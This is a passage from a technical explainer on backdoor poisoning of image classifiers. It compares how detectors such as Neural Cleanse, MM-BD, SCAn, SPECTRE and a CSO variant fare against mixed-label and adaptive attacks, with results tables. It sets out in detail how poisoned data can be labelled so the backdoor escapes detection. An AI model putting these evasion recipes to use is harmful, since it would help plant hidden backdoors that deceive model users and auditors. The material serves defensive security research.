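| CIFAR-10, pixel | 78 → 10 | 100 → 84 | 68 → 20 | 80 → 42 | 100 → 84 |
| CIFAR-10, semi-transparent patch | 60 → 48 | 90 → 78 | 52 → 12 | 28 → 22 | 74 → 74 |
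| GTSRB, patch | 90 → 44 | 22 → 18 | 70 → 40 | 98 → 42 | 88 → 74 |
| GTSRB, chessboard | 44 → 18 | 34 → 20 | 18 → 10 | 50 → 38 | 78 → 20 |
| GTSRB, pixel | 40 → 44 | 36 → 40 | 72 → 38 | 84 → 34 | 80 → 48 |
| GTSRB, semi-transparent patch | 60 → 58 | 56 → 30 | 52 → 68 | 98 → 90 | 100 → 62 |
| TinyImageNet, patch | 100 → 84 | 50 → 40 | 96 → 60 | – | 28 → 40 |
| TinyImageNet, chessboard | 96 → 52 | 100 → 64 | 18 → 0 | – | 86 → 28 |
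| TinyImageNet, pixels | 44 → 30 | 44 → 32 | 60 → 30 | – | 82 → 50 |
| TinyImageNet, semi-transparent patch | 50 → 52 | 64 → 56 | 50 → 46 | – | 94 → 66 |

On CIFAR-10, the results largely match what we would expect from the objectives. Neural Cleanse loses 38.5 percentage points on average and MM-BD 36.5, while PT-RED loses 9. The patch trigger lowers PT-RED's average loss because PT-RED's score on it was already very low. Over the other three triggers, PT-RED, which searches by pair, still loses only about 13 points, compared with 36 for Neural Cleanse and 40 for MM-BD. UNICORN and BTI-DBF each lose an average of 18.5 points over the four triggers.

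The advantage of searching by pair is much less clear on the other two datasets, where the attacks have seven source classes. On GTSRB, Neural Cleanse loses an average of 17.5 points, MM-BD 14 and PT-RED 10. But PT-RED started from an average of 37%, so it loses about a quarter of its detections, much like the other two. On TinyImageNet, Neural Cleanse loses 18 points, MM-BD 22 and PT-RED 16.5.

PT-RED may have had worse conditions on these datasets, since it received only ten clean images per class, compared with 100 on CIFAR-10. The number of class pairs also rises from 90 on CIFAR-10 to 1,806 on GTSRB. Wang and colleagues found a full search impractical on datasets with many classes and ran PT-RED once per target class instead, which turns it into a pooled search. Yang and colleagues state that they kept PT-RED's default settings but do not say how they handled the number of pairs. If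 they also ran it once per target class, PT-RED would have had no advantage over Neural Cleanse in this respect.

Mixed labels lower the score in 31 of the 36 comparisons for Neural Cleanse, PT-RED and MM-BD. Four of the five exceptions are rises of two or four points, which could easily be chance with ten models per attack. The fifth is MM-BD's score on the semi-transparent GTSRB patch, which rises from 52% to 68%. The dirty-label version of that attack leaked to only 11% of images from unintended classes, so mixed labels had little leakage to remove. This could explain why the score did not fall, but not why it rose by 16 points.

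The result for the pixel trigger on GTSRB is harder to explain by leakage. Mixed labels reduced the trigger's collateral damage from 86% to 4%, so Neural Cleanse's score should have fallen sharply, but it rose from 40% to 44%. Neural Cleanse may have been detecting something other than the trigger in these models, since it wasn't built to find a faint change to one pixel. Wang and colleagues had also found it weak on single-pixel attacks. Yet the same kind of trigger on CIFAR-10 produced Neural Cleanse's largest drop, from 78% to 10%.

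Across all twelve attacks, the drop in collateral damage is almost uncorrelated with the drop in Neural Cleanse's score (correlation about −0.05). In the four CIFAR-10 attacks, collateral damage fell by 30 to 35 points, but the detector's score fell by 12 to 68. Averages over ten models may hide a closer relationship, because leakage varies greatly between models and classes. The evidence so far supports the claim that mixed labels make a pooled search less reliable, but it does not show that collateral damage determines how much less reliable the search becomes.

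### What else differs between the two versions

The lower scores are unlikely to result simply from the mixed-label training sets having twice as many triggered images. In Wang and colleagues' toy problem, more mislabelled points made the target class stand out more. If an attacker with 100 patched images mislabelled all of them, a detector would probably find that backdoor more easily than one made with 50. The advantage of mixed labels may therefore be even larger than the table suggests when attacks with the same total number of triggered images are compared.

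The extra images narrow the backdoor to cats and also weaken the general link between the patch and "dog", since only half of the patched training images now carry that label. Either change could shrink a detection statistic. Adding 50 patched cats labelled "cat" instead would weaken the link without training the network on patched frogs or horses. If a detector's scores fell as much on models trained this way, the drop would come from the weaker link rather than the narrower backdoor. However, this test would also make the attack less successful on cats, so it would need some adjustment to be fair.

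The mixed-label attacks on TinyImageNet are also weaker, which could lower PT-RED's scores in particular. With π at 0.8, PT-RED needs a perturbation that works on 80% of the images in a source class. These triggers work on about 85% of the images on average, so they will fall below 80% for some models and classes, and PT-RED then has to look for a larger perturbation. Its biggest drop in the table, from 100% to 64%, is on the TinyImageNet chessboard attack, whose success rate fell from 98% to 85%.

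CIFAR-10 provides the cleanest comparison. Attack success changed by no more than 3.5 points for any trigger, and the chessboard trigger succeeded slightly more often with mixed labels (94%) than with dirty labels (90.5%). Yet Neural Cleanse's score on the chessboard fell from 70% to 42% and MM-BD's fell from 32% to zero, so a weaker attack cannot explain these drops. The GTSRB comparison is nearly as clean, since attack success changed by at most two points.

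A high detection score is less useful if the detector also flags many clean models. Neural Cleanse still named the right target in 84% of the trials on the mixed-label TinyImageNet patch, which it could not have done by guessing among 40 classes. But it passed only 10% of the clean TinyImageNet models, so its alarms were almost no help in telling whether a model had a backdoor. PT-RED scored only 40% on the same attack but passed all the clean models, which makes its result more useful in practice. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, PT-RED kept most of its detections under mixed labels but passed only 62% of clean models, while MM-BD passed 86% and missed most of the mixed-label backdoors.

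## How an adaptive attack targets the assumption behind a detector

Mixed-label poisoning lowered the scores of five detectors, although Yang and colleagues had not tailored it to any of them. An adaptive attack is tailored to a particular detector. The tester identifies an assumption about backdoors that the detector relies on, builds a backdoor that violates it, and checks that the trigger still works and the model remains accurate on clean inputs. Neural Cleanse, for instance, relies on the assumption that a small alteration is enough to activate the backdoor. A tester could attack it with a faint pattern spread over the whole image, because a mask that reproduces such a pattern has to be large. If the model still classifies cats with this pattern as dogs and Neural Cleanse does not flag the model, the detector has missed a working backdoor.

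*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) points out that finding backdoored examples is ill-defined without any assumptions. Every detector therefore relies on an assumption that a tester can attack, even if its designers never stated it.

### The practice in research on adversarial examples

Researchers first used adaptive attacks as routine tests in work on a different problem, adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an ordinary input with a small change that makes a trained model misclassify it. The attacker poisons no training data and usually finds the change by following the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to each pixel.

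*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences against adversarial examples that the machine-learning conference ICLR had accepted that year. Seven of them seemed strong because their gradients were missing or misleading, which kept the usual attacks from finding adversarial examples that still existed. Athalye and colleagues found ways around the bad gradients and defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially. One defence re-encoded each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros. The model had 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its designers' own attack, but the new attack reduced that to 0% with changes of the same size.

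Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence is final, using any knowledge of the defence that the threat model allows. The threat model is a description of what the attacker can know and do. If the designers then change the defence, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive, and they need a new one that takes the change into account. Athalye and colleagues also point out that one successful attack proves a defence can fail, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A detector may therefore pass an adaptive test only because the attack was poor.

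*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team then defeated all thirteen recent defences they selected, although the designers of almost all of them had run adaptive tests. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. The attacks by Tramèr and colleagues used only known techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers, but no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. They conclude that adaptive testing cannot be automated.

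Adaptive attacks are harder to develop for backdoors than for adversarial examples. An attacker looking for an adversarial example can try thousands of small changes to an input on the same trained model, while one who poisons data must choose it before training and train a new model to see the effect of every change. An adaptive backdoor attack therefore depends more on reasoning about what the network will learn than on trial and error.

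### Latent separability

The clearest worked example for backdoors concerns latent separability, an assumption behind many detectors that search a training set for poisoned images. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and records each image's representation, usually from the last layer before the output. For each class c, this gives a set

H_c = { f(x) : x has the label c },

where f(x) is now the representation of image x and not the predicted class. Under the assumption, H_dog splits into two clusters, one of real dogs and one of patched cats, while each of the other classes forms a single cluster.

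Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, offer two complementary explanations for the split. The first is that the patch must produce a signal strong enough to outweigh the evidence for "cat", and this signal sets patched cats apart from real dogs. The second is that detecting a patch is a different task from recognising a dog, and nothing in ordinary training pushes the network to represent the two groups in the same way.

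Two detectors from 2018 use the split directly. Spectral Signatures, by Tran, Li and Madry, analyses how the representations in a class vary and gives each image an outlier score. The defender removes the images with the highest scores. Tan and Shokri (2019) note in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* that this works when the average representation of the poisoned images is far enough from that of the clean ones. Activation Clustering compresses each representation to 10–15 numbers and divides every class into two clusters. It does this even for a clean class, so the defender has to judge whether the division indicates poisoning. One way is to train a new model without one of the clusters and see how it classifies the images left out.

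### TaCT and the detector built to catch it

Tang and colleagues designed TaCT, the early form of mixed-label poisoning, to attack an assumption of this kind. They observed that existing detectors rely on the trigger largely determining an image's representation, whatever else the image shows. TaCT's cover images weaken the trigger's influence. When Tang and colleagues plotted the representations along their two main directions of variation, poisoned and clean images of the target class were clearly separated after an ordinary attack but intermingled after TaCT.

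TaCT was tested on 1,376 traffic-sign classifiers, one for each combination of 43 target classes and 32 triggers. At a setting that caught 95% of the poisoned classes, Activation Clustering also flagged 77.5% of the clean ones, compared with none under ordinary dirty-label attacks. Neural Cleanse's false-alarm rate rose from 9.4% to 95.3%. At its usual threshold, Neural Cleanse found the target class in only 89 of the 1,376 models. TaCT was less effective against Activation Clustering on CIFAR-10, where the false-alarm rate reached 21.1%.

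Tang and colleagues then built a detector, SCAn, that caught their own attack. SCAn treats each representation as the sum of two parts,

r = μ + ε,

where μ is what all members of a class have in common and ε is the variation between them, such as pose and lighting. It assumes that ε follows the same distribution in every class, and estimates that distribution from a small set of clean images. For each class it then compares two descriptions of the data: one group centred on a single μ, or two groups with different centres but the same spread. The comparison gives the statistic

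J = 2 log [ P(representations | two groups) / P(representations | one group) ].

A description with two centres has more freedom to fit the data, so a positive J alone does not indicate poisoning. SCAn flags a class only if its J is far above those of the other classes. Because SCAn learns the normal spread from other data, it can separate two overlapping groups that simple clustering would merge. When set to catch 95% of poisoned classes on the TaCT models, it flagged 0.15% of clean classes for traffic signs and none for CIFAR-10.

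Neither of two adaptive tests by SCAn's designers defeated it. The first considered an attacker who trains a copy of the model to estimate the spread that SCAn uses. Tang and colleagues trained 100 models that differed only in their random starting weights. The estimates from any two models differed by about as much as the size of the estimates themselves, so a copy would be of little help. In the second test, a search algorithm adjusted TaCT's trigger to lower J, with a new training run at every step. After 10,000 steps, which took a month on two graphics processors, it had made no progress.

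That test takes a lot of effort, but it is narrow because the search changed only the trigger's appearance, not the rule for labelling the images. Qi and colleagues changed the labelling rule, and their attacks got past SCAn.

### How the attacks of Qi and colleagues work

Qi and colleagues assume an attacker who can only contribute data, the situation the detectors were built for. They designed two attacks that follow the same two-part plan. Adaptive-Blend lays a faint picture over the whole image, and Adaptive-Patch uses small patches.

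One is a set of regularization samples, which are images that carry the trigger and keep their correct labels. The attacker adds the trigger to images from all classes and divides them at random. In symbols, an image of class y receives the label

t with probability 1 − η, and y with probability η,

where t is the target class and η sets the share of regularization samples. One patched cat may get the label "dog" while the next keeps the label "cat".

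The linear classifier from the earlier sections shows what this does to the trigger. Let the push of a trigger **v** be the amount by which it favours "dog" over "cat", **w**dog·**v** − **w**cat·**v**. Let the lead of a clean cat **x** be the amount by which the classifier prefers "cat" to "dog" for that image, **w**cat·**x** − **w**dog·**x**. If the attacker labels a patched cat **x**₁ "dog" and leaves a patched cat **x**₂ with its own label, the classifier has to satisfy

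lead(**x**₁) + τ ≤ push ≤ lead(**x**₂) − τ.

This is possible only if the lead of **x**₂ exceeds that of **x**₁ by at least 2τ. Since the attacker chose the two groups at random, nothing about cats in general creates such a gap, and the classifier has to find it in incidental details of the particular pictures. The patch alone no longer determines the label. Qi and colleagues expect that a deep network must also combine the trigger with other features of each image to fit the random labels, and that the poisoned images therefore lose the one strong signal that set them apart.

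Capping the push also makes the attack less reliable. The attacker partly makes up for this by using weakened versions of the trigger in the training data and the full trigger at test time. In the linear classifier, doubling a trigger's strength doubles its push, so a trigger that is just strong enough to change the classifier's output in training can, at full strength, overcome the cat class's lead on most cat images. The weakened triggers also differ from image to image, which should keep the poisoned images from forming a compact cluster.

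### Results on CIFAR-10

Qi and colleagues compared their Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch attacks with six ordinary ones. Each attack used 150 poisoned images with the target label, or 0.3% of CIFAR-10's training set. The six ordinary attacks were BadNet, which uses a patch; Blend, which uses a faint overlay; Dynamic and ISSBA, which compute a different trigger for each image; a clean-label attack; and TaCT. TaCT and Adaptive-Blend also each add 150 correctly labelled images with the trigger, and Adaptive-Patch adds 300.

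The fourth detector in the comparison is SPECTRE, which Hayase and colleagues introduced in 2021. It scores images with robust statistics, which a few outliers cannot distort much, and removes images only from the class with the most suspicious score.

The four middle columns of the table show the percentage of the poisoned images with the target label that each detector removed. The last column shows how often the attack succeeded after Qi and colleagues retrained the model on the data that SPECTRE left. All figures are averages over three runs.

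| Attack | Success, no defence (%) | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE | Success after SPECTRE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 89.0 | 53.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 5.7 |
| BadNet | 99.9 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 0.8 |
| ISSBA | 95.3 | 63.5 | 0.0 | 91.8 | 100.0 | 1.0 |
| Dynamic | 97.5 | 87.8 | 30.6 | 62.9 | 99.8 | 7.7 |
| Clean-label | 93.6 | 94.4 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 1.6 |
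| TaCT | 96.5 | 62.9 | 33.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 1.7 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 76.5 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.9 | 69.0 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 97.5 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.8 |

SPECTRE provides the strongest evidence, because it removed between 96.4% and 100% of the poison in the six ordinary attacks and almost none in the two adaptive ones. Activation Clustering and SCAn removed none of the poison in Adaptive-Blend, but this is much weaker evidence because both detectors also missed ordinary Blend completely.

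Removing most of the poison does not always prevent a backdoor. Spectral Signatures removed 62.9% of TaCT's mislabelled images, but the remaining images, about 56, were enough to plant the backdoor again, and the trigger still worked 96.4% of the time on the retrained model.

The test conditions favoured the defender. Qi and colleagues set SPECTRE and Spectral Signatures to remove 1.5 times as many images as the attacker had mislabelled, though a real defender would not know how many were mislabelled. SPECTRE removed 225 images from one class, and against Adaptive-Patch practically all of them were clean. Qi and colleagues also ran each detector on models trained with and without data augmentation (random flips and crops of the training images) and reported the better result.

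A direct measure of separation agrees with these scores. The silhouette score of an image is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is its average distance to images in its own group and b its average distance to those in the other group. The average is close to 0 if clean and poisoned images overlap, and approaches 1 as they move apart. It was between 0.26 and 0.47 for the ordinary attacks, 0.11 for Adaptive-Blend and 0.09 for Adaptive-Patch.

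When Qi and colleagues fitted a boundary knowing which images were poisoned, the clean and poisoned images still differed, though far less than after an ordinary attack. The detectors had missed a difference that was still present, and some later detectors do withstand these attacks. An attacker who controls training can go further, as Tan and Shokri showed by training a network to make its representations of poisoned and clean images as hard to tell apart as possible.

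Results on other datasets and networks are less uniform. On Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs, SPECTRE removed all of the poison in ordinary Blend and none in Adaptive-Blend, but Adaptive-Blend succeeded only 61% of the time, compared with 93% for Blend. When Qi and colleagues used VGG-16, a different network design, on CIFAR-10, Spectral Signatures removed more than half of the poison in both adaptive attacks. On GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs, Spectral Signatures removed 74% of the mislabelled images in Adaptive-Patch, but it also removed a quarter of the clean data.

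### What each ingredient contributes

Adaptive-Blend differs from ordinary Blend in both its labels and its triggers, so Qi and colleagues also ran versions with only one of the changes. All four versions have 150 mislabelled images.

| Version of the blended attack | Success, no defence (%) | Poison removed by SPECTRE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Blend | 89.0 | 96.4 |
| Weaker, varied triggers only | 89.0 | 67.3 |
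| Regularization samples only | 52.1 | 28.0 |
| Both | 76.5 | 6.9 |

The regularization samples hide the poison more than the triggers do, but used alone they reduce the attack's success by over a third. The triggers recover much of that loss and also help hide the poison. The comparison for Adaptive-Patch is an attack that uses the same varied patches without regularization samples. SPECTRE removed 94.7% of that attack's poison.

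The number of regularization samples sets the trade-off between the attack's reliability and its concealment. In the next table, Adaptive-Blend always has 150 mislabelled images, and only the number of correctly labelled ones varies.

| Regularization samples | Success, no defence (%) | Poison removed by SPECTRE (%) | Success after SPECTRE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0 | 67.3 | 9.1 |
| 50 | 86.5 | 45.3 | 29.2 |
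| 100 | 83.9 | 37.1 | 37.9 |
| 150 | 76.5 | 6.9 | 69.0 |
| 200 | 74.1 | 0.0 | 78.2 |

SPECTRE removed nothing at 200 samples or more, so adding more only weakened the attack. With 450 samples, the attack's success rate was 56.5%. In the last row, the attack seems to work better after the defence than before it, which suggests how much these averages vary by chance.

Qi and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations for the adaptive attacks' success. Using little poison is not enough to evade SPECTRE, which removed 84% of the poison in ordinary Blend even when there were only 50 poisoned images. Using more triggered images in total is not enough either, since SPECTRE removed at least 98.7% of the poison from every ordinary attack except TaCT when each used 300 mislabelled images.

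The attacks also work only within a range of poisoning rates. With 50 mislabelled images, Adaptive-Blend succeeded 18% of the time. With 1,000, or 2% of the training set, both adaptive attacks became much easier to detect. Qi and colleagues think this happens because the network sees the trigger so often that it learns a strong signal for it, despite the regularization samples. A tester who uses a high poisoning rate may therefore overestimate how well a detector works at lower rates.

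### An attack fitted to one assumption

Adaptive-Patch defeats all four clustering detectors but has no particular advantage against detectors that work in other ways. Qi and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to reconstruct the trigger and then retrained the model to ignore it. This cut the success rate of Adaptive-Patch from 97.5% to 2.2%, almost as low as the 1.7% for the ordinary BadNet patch. Neural Cleanse looks for small triggers, and random labels don't make a patch larger. It hardly affected the two blended attacks, whose triggers cover the whole image.

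STRIP checks each image that reaches a trained model by overlaying it on several clean ones, and flags the image if the model's prediction barely changes. It caught 99.9% of the test images with Adaptive-Patch's full trigger. The attacker can respond by using a weaker trigger at test time. With the weakest one that Qi and colleagues tried, STRIP caught only 5.3% of the images, but the attack succeeded on just 25.6%.

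Tramèr and colleagues' warning about reusing attacks designed for other defenses therefore also applies to Adaptive-Patch and Adaptive-Blend. Adaptive-Patch is a demanding test for a detector that doesn't cluster training images, but it isn't an adaptive one, because it wasn't designed for that detector. Yang and colleagues tested their own model-inspection detector against Adaptive-Blend and also against a second attack designed for that detector.

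### Two ways of mixing labels

Adaptive-Blend and mixed-label poisoning both include correctly labelled images with the trigger, but they differ in how those images are selected. Mixed-label poisoning selects them by class, while the attacks of Qi and colleagues, including Adaptive-Blend, select them at random, so cats and frogs with the trigger each appear with both correct and incorrect labels.

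With class-based labels, the trigger in a linear classifier must raise the "dog" score relative to "cat" by at least a certain amount, and relative to "frog" by at most a certain amount. These limits don't conflict because they apply to different pairs of classes. Random labels put both limits on the same pair, which weakens the trigger everywhere. These attacks have no unintended source classes, so there is no collateral damage to reduce.

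The difference strongly affects detectors that search the training set. SCAn and SPECTRE both removed 100% of TaCT's mislabelled images on CIFAR-10, so mixing labels by class did not hide the poison from them. Qi and colleagues also gave TaCT the varied triggers of Adaptive-Patch and the same proportion of correctly labelled images. SPECTRE still removed between 90% and 99.3% of the poison, depending on the number of mislabelled images, compared with at most 6% for Adaptive-Patch. The two attacks then differed mainly in how they chose which patched images to mislabel, so Adaptive-Patch's random choice is the likely reason for the gap. TaCT's mislabelled images are all patched pictures of one class, such as cats, and so resemble each other more than those in Adaptive-Patch, which come from every class.

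TaCT did better on GTSRB, where Activation Clustering, SCAn and SPECTRE removed none of its poison. But SCAn and SPECTRE also removed none of the poison from ordinary Blend on that dataset, so most of this failure probably has little to do with the labels. Tang and colleagues had found SCAn almost perfect against TaCT on the same dataset, with mislabelled images making up 2% of the training set. Qi and colleagues used 0.3%, which may have left SCAn too few images to recognise as a second group.

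Mixing labels by class gives an attacker with little data an advantage. With only 50 mislabelled images on CIFAR-10, TaCT succeeded 93.9% of the time, against 75.1% for Adaptive-Patch and 18.1% for Adaptive-Blend. Yang and colleagues mislabel the same number in their mixed-label patch attack on CIFAR-10, but they tested it only on detectors that inspect the finished model. SPECTRE removed all of TaCT's poison even at 50 images, so a defender who also has the training set might well find the 50 patched cat images that Yang and colleagues mislabel.

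## Class subspace orthogonalization under both tests

Yang and colleagues ran both tests on their own modified version of the detector MM-BD. Their modification, class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), makes the detector's search avoid the features the network normally uses to recognise a class. They also added CSO to two other existing detectors, Neural Cleanse and PT-RED.

### Why natural features can hide a backdoor

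In a backdoored model, the statistic for "dog" comes partly from the trigger and partly from what the network has learned about real dogs, such as snouts and ears, which Yang and colleagues call intrinsic features. The other nine classes have only their intrinsic features, but MM-BD compares the totals without separating the two contributions.

Suppose intrinsic features alone allow margins between 20 and 40 for the ten classes, with 22 for "dog", and the trigger adds 15 to the margin for "dog". The total of 37 is within the range of the other classes, so MM-BD does not detect the backdoor. If the search could leave out intrinsic features, the margin for "dog" would be 15 and the others would be about zero, so the same backdoor would stand out.

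Orthogonalization should also reduce false alarms, because it would remove most of the extreme margin that a very easily recognised class can reach in a clean model.

### The linear case

Yang and colleagues motivate the method with a linear classifier and a simpler detector, which looks for the largest logit instead of the largest margin. For each class k it computes

l_k = max **w**k·**y**, over all inputs **y** with ‖**y**‖ = 1.

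The limit on length is necessary because a longer input could always produce a larger logit.

The derivation assumes that the weight vector of an ordinary class is a sum of its clean training examples **y**ᵢ, each multiplied by some γᵢ that is zero or positive. The weight vector for "dog" also contains a patched cat **b**:

**w**k = Σ γᵢ**y**ᵢ for every class other than "dog",

**w**dog = Σ γᵢ**y**ᵢ + α**b**, with α > 0.

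CSO further restricts the search to inputs **y** that are orthogonal (at right angles) to every clean training example of the class under test, so **y**·**y**ᵢ = 0 for all of them. For an ordinary class, every term of **w**k·**y** is then zero, and so is l_k. For "dog", the terms for real dogs vanish and only α**b**·**y** remains. Its maximum is the length of the part of α**b** that is orthogonal to all the real dogs. This is above zero unless the patched cat is a combination of real dogs, so "dog" becomes the only class with a positive score.

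In a two-dimensional example with three classes, a clean dog is the vector (1, 0), a clean cat is (0, −1) and a clean ship is (−0.6, 0.8). The trigger adds (1, 3), so a patched cat is (1, 2). The weight vector for "dog" is twice the clean dog plus the patched cat, or (2, 0) + (1, 2) = (3, 2).

| Class | Clean image | Weight vector | Largest logit | Largest logit with orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
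| Dog | (1, 0) | (3, 2) | 3.6 | 2 |
| Cat | (0, −1) | (0, −3) | 3 | 0 |
| Ship | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−3, 4) | 5 | 0 |

The patched cat has a logit of 7 for "dog", 5 for "ship" and −6 for "cat", so the backdoor works. Without orthogonality, the largest logit of a class is the length of its weight vector, and "ship" has the highest. With orthogonality, the only directions left for "ship" are (0.8, 0.6) and its opposite, and both give a logit of zero. For "dog", the search can use (0, 1), which gives a logit of 2.

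The result depends on the angle between the patched cat and the real dogs. If the trigger had turned the cat into (3, 0), which points the same way as a clean dog, orthogonalization would have removed the backdoor along with everything else. *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, 2026) reports this kind of failure for backdoors in learned control programs for mobile networks. When the trigger lies along the legitimate signal, a linear projection-based detector does no better than chance, although a nonlinear classifier can still separate the two perfectly.

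The assumption about the weights is also stronger than it looks. Yang and colleagues write that it holds for a multiclass linear support vector machine or a multiclass version of the Perceptron, two standard ways of training a linear classifier. But the usual forms of both methods also subtract examples of competing classes from a class's weight vector. Subtracting them would leave the other classes with scores above zero.

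Strict orthogonality would not work on raw CIFAR-10 images either. Each image has 3,072 numbers, and 5,000 dog pictures would normally span the whole space, so no direction orthogonal to all of them would be left to search.

### From the linear case to a deep network

The practical method avoids that problem by using the network's internal features and about ten clean images per class, and by discouraging overlap instead of forbidding it. Let a(**x**) be the last convolutional layer's features for an image **x**, and let h be the rest of the network, which turns these features into class scores.

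The detector first has to find out which features are intrinsic to each class. For class k it learns a mask **v**ₖ, which gives every feature a number between 0 and 1, by minimising

Σ [ L( h( a(**x**) ⊙ **v**ₖ ), k ) − L( h( a(**x**) ⊙ (1 − **v**ₖ) ), k ) ]

over the clean images of that class. As before, L is the cross-entropy loss and ⊙ means multiplication element by element. The first term is low if the network can still recognise a dog from the features the mask keeps. The second, which the formula subtracts, is high if it can't recognise a dog from the rest. A good mask for "dog" therefore keeps the features that identify dogs and drops those that dog pictures merely happen to contain.

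Next comes the penalty. For a candidate input **z** and a class t, it is

C_t(**z**) = average of max( 0, cos( a(**z**), **v**ₜ ⊙ a(**x**) ) ) over the clean images **x** of class t.

The cosine of two feature vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are orthogonal and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Rectification takes the maximum of the cosine and 0, so a negative cosine counts as 0. Without it, the search could lower its loss by moving as far as possible from dog-like features, which does not help reveal a trigger.

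MMBD-CSO adds this penalty to MM-BD's search for the largest margin. For each class it minimises

−[ g_t(**z**) − max g_k(**z**) ] + λC_t(**z**),

where g_t is the logit of class t, k ranges over the other classes, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Yang and colleagues use λ = 400, so a reduction of 0.1 in the average cosine counts as much as an increase of 40 in the margin. Once the search is over, the detector uses only the margin as its statistic and applies MM-BD's usual test for an outlier.

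The next table shows what each part of the method contributes on CIFAR-10. Both attacks use the patch trigger with one source class, at the usual rates of 0.1%. The first column gives the percentage of clean models that the detector passed.

| Version of the detector | Clean models | Patch, dirty labels | Patch, mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBD-CSO | 96 | 96 | 70 |
| One mask shared by all classes | 98 | 88 | 36 |
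| No rectification | 96 | 70 | 32 |
| Largest logit instead of largest margin | 96 | 88 | 46 |
| λ = 100 | 84 | 70 | 44 |
| Features from the ninth convolutional layer | 88 | 74 | 56 |
| One clean image per class | 70 | 84 | 44 |
| MM-BD without CSO | 86 | 66 | 40 |

Sharing one mask between all classes lowers performance by 8 points on the dirty-label attack and by 34 on the mixed-label attack, where the detector then does slightly worse than MM-BD. The version that uses the largest logit, which the linear derivation describes, also does much worse on mixed labels. So orthogonality alone does not explain how well MMBD-CSO performs.

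The method is less sensitive to the quality of the clean images. With five images per class instead of ten, it still scored 96% and 68%. When 30% of the images had wrong labels, it scored 90% and 66%, and blurring the images or changing their colours made almost no difference. The clean images came from the original training data, which a real defender would not have, but the results with altered images suggest this matters little.

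### Scores under mixed labels

CSO improves detection of mixed-label backdoors, but they remain harder to detect than dirty-label ones. The table shows how the three detectors score with CSO added on the same twelve attacks as before. Each entry lists the dirty-label score first, then the mixed-label score.

| Dataset and trigger | MMBD-CSO | Neural Cleanse with CSO | PT-RED with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|
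| CIFAR-10, patch | 96 → 70 | 90 → 66 | 12 → 16 |
| CIFAR-10, chessboard | 78 → 66 | 82 → 54 | 100 → 100 |
| CIFAR-10, pixel | 100 → 94 | 96 → 38 | 100 → 92 |
| CIFAR-10, semi-transparent patch | 84 → 78 | 76 → 74 | 98 → 90 |
| GTSRB, patch | 92 → 58 | 92 → 60 | 36 → 20 |
| GTSRB, chessboard | 80 → 44 | 64 → 30 | 54 → 40 |
| GTSRB, pixel | 96 → 68 | 72 → 50 | 62 → 54 |
| GTSRB, semi-transparent patch | 100 → 92 | 82 → 66 | 66 → 56 |
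| TinyImageNet, patch | 100 → 66 | 100 → 100 | 64 → 60 |
| TinyImageNet, chessboard | 68 → 30 | 100 → 58 | 100 → 66 |
| TinyImageNet, pixels | 88 → 68 | 62 → 48 | 70 → 54 |
| TinyImageNet, semi-transparent patch | 100 → 80 | 76 → 50 | 70 → 68 |

Over all twelve attacks, MMBD-CSO averages 90% with dirty labels and 68% with mixed labels, while MM-BD averages 54.5% and 30%. The penalty adds about 36 to 38 points in both cases, so mixed labels lower the two averages by similar amounts, 22 points for MMBD-CSO and 24 for MM-BD. MMBD-CSO loses a smaller share of its detections, a quarter compared with 44% for MM-BD.

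MMBD-CSO passed 96% of clean models on CIFAR-10, 86% on GTSRB and 88% on TinyImageNet, about ten points more than MM-BD on each dataset, so the improvement does not come from flagging more models.

Yang and colleagues call MMBD-CSO the best detector overall. For mixed labels on TinyImageNet, PT-RED with CSO is at least as good, averaging 62% to MMBD-CSO's 61%, and it passed every clean model. It also beat MMBD-CSO on two of the four mixed-label attacks on CIFAR-10, though there it passed only 72% of clean models and used 100 clean images per class.

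Most of the CIFAR-10 results come from one network design, ResNet-18. When Yang and colleagues repeated the patch attack on two other designs, mixed labels had a much larger effect.

| Network | MM-BD | MMBD-CSO |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 66 → 40 | 96 → 70 |
| VGG-16 | 68 → 0 | 92 → 36 |
| Vision transformer | 42 → 0 | 78 → 20 |

Yang and colleagues cite these scores as evidence that the method carries over to other networks, and MMBD-CSO beats MM-BD on both. But its scores drop by 56 and 58 points with mixed labels, compared with 26 on ResNet-18, and it misses four out of five mixed-label backdoors in the transformer. The paper gives no attack success rates for these two networks, so part of the drop could come from weaker backdoors. It also gives no false-alarm rates for them.

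### More correctly labelled images

Equal dirty and clean rates are not the hardest setting for MMBD-CSO. Yang and colleagues also tested it in the CIFAR-10 experiment where they kept the 50 mislabelled cats and varied the number of correctly labelled patched images.

| Clean rate (%) | Correctly labelled patched images | Collateral damage (%) | MMBD-CSO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 54.3 | 96 |
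| 0.05 | 25 | 29.3 | 76 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 24.6 | 70 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 12.5 | 62 |
| 0.3 | 150 | 11.8 | 46 |

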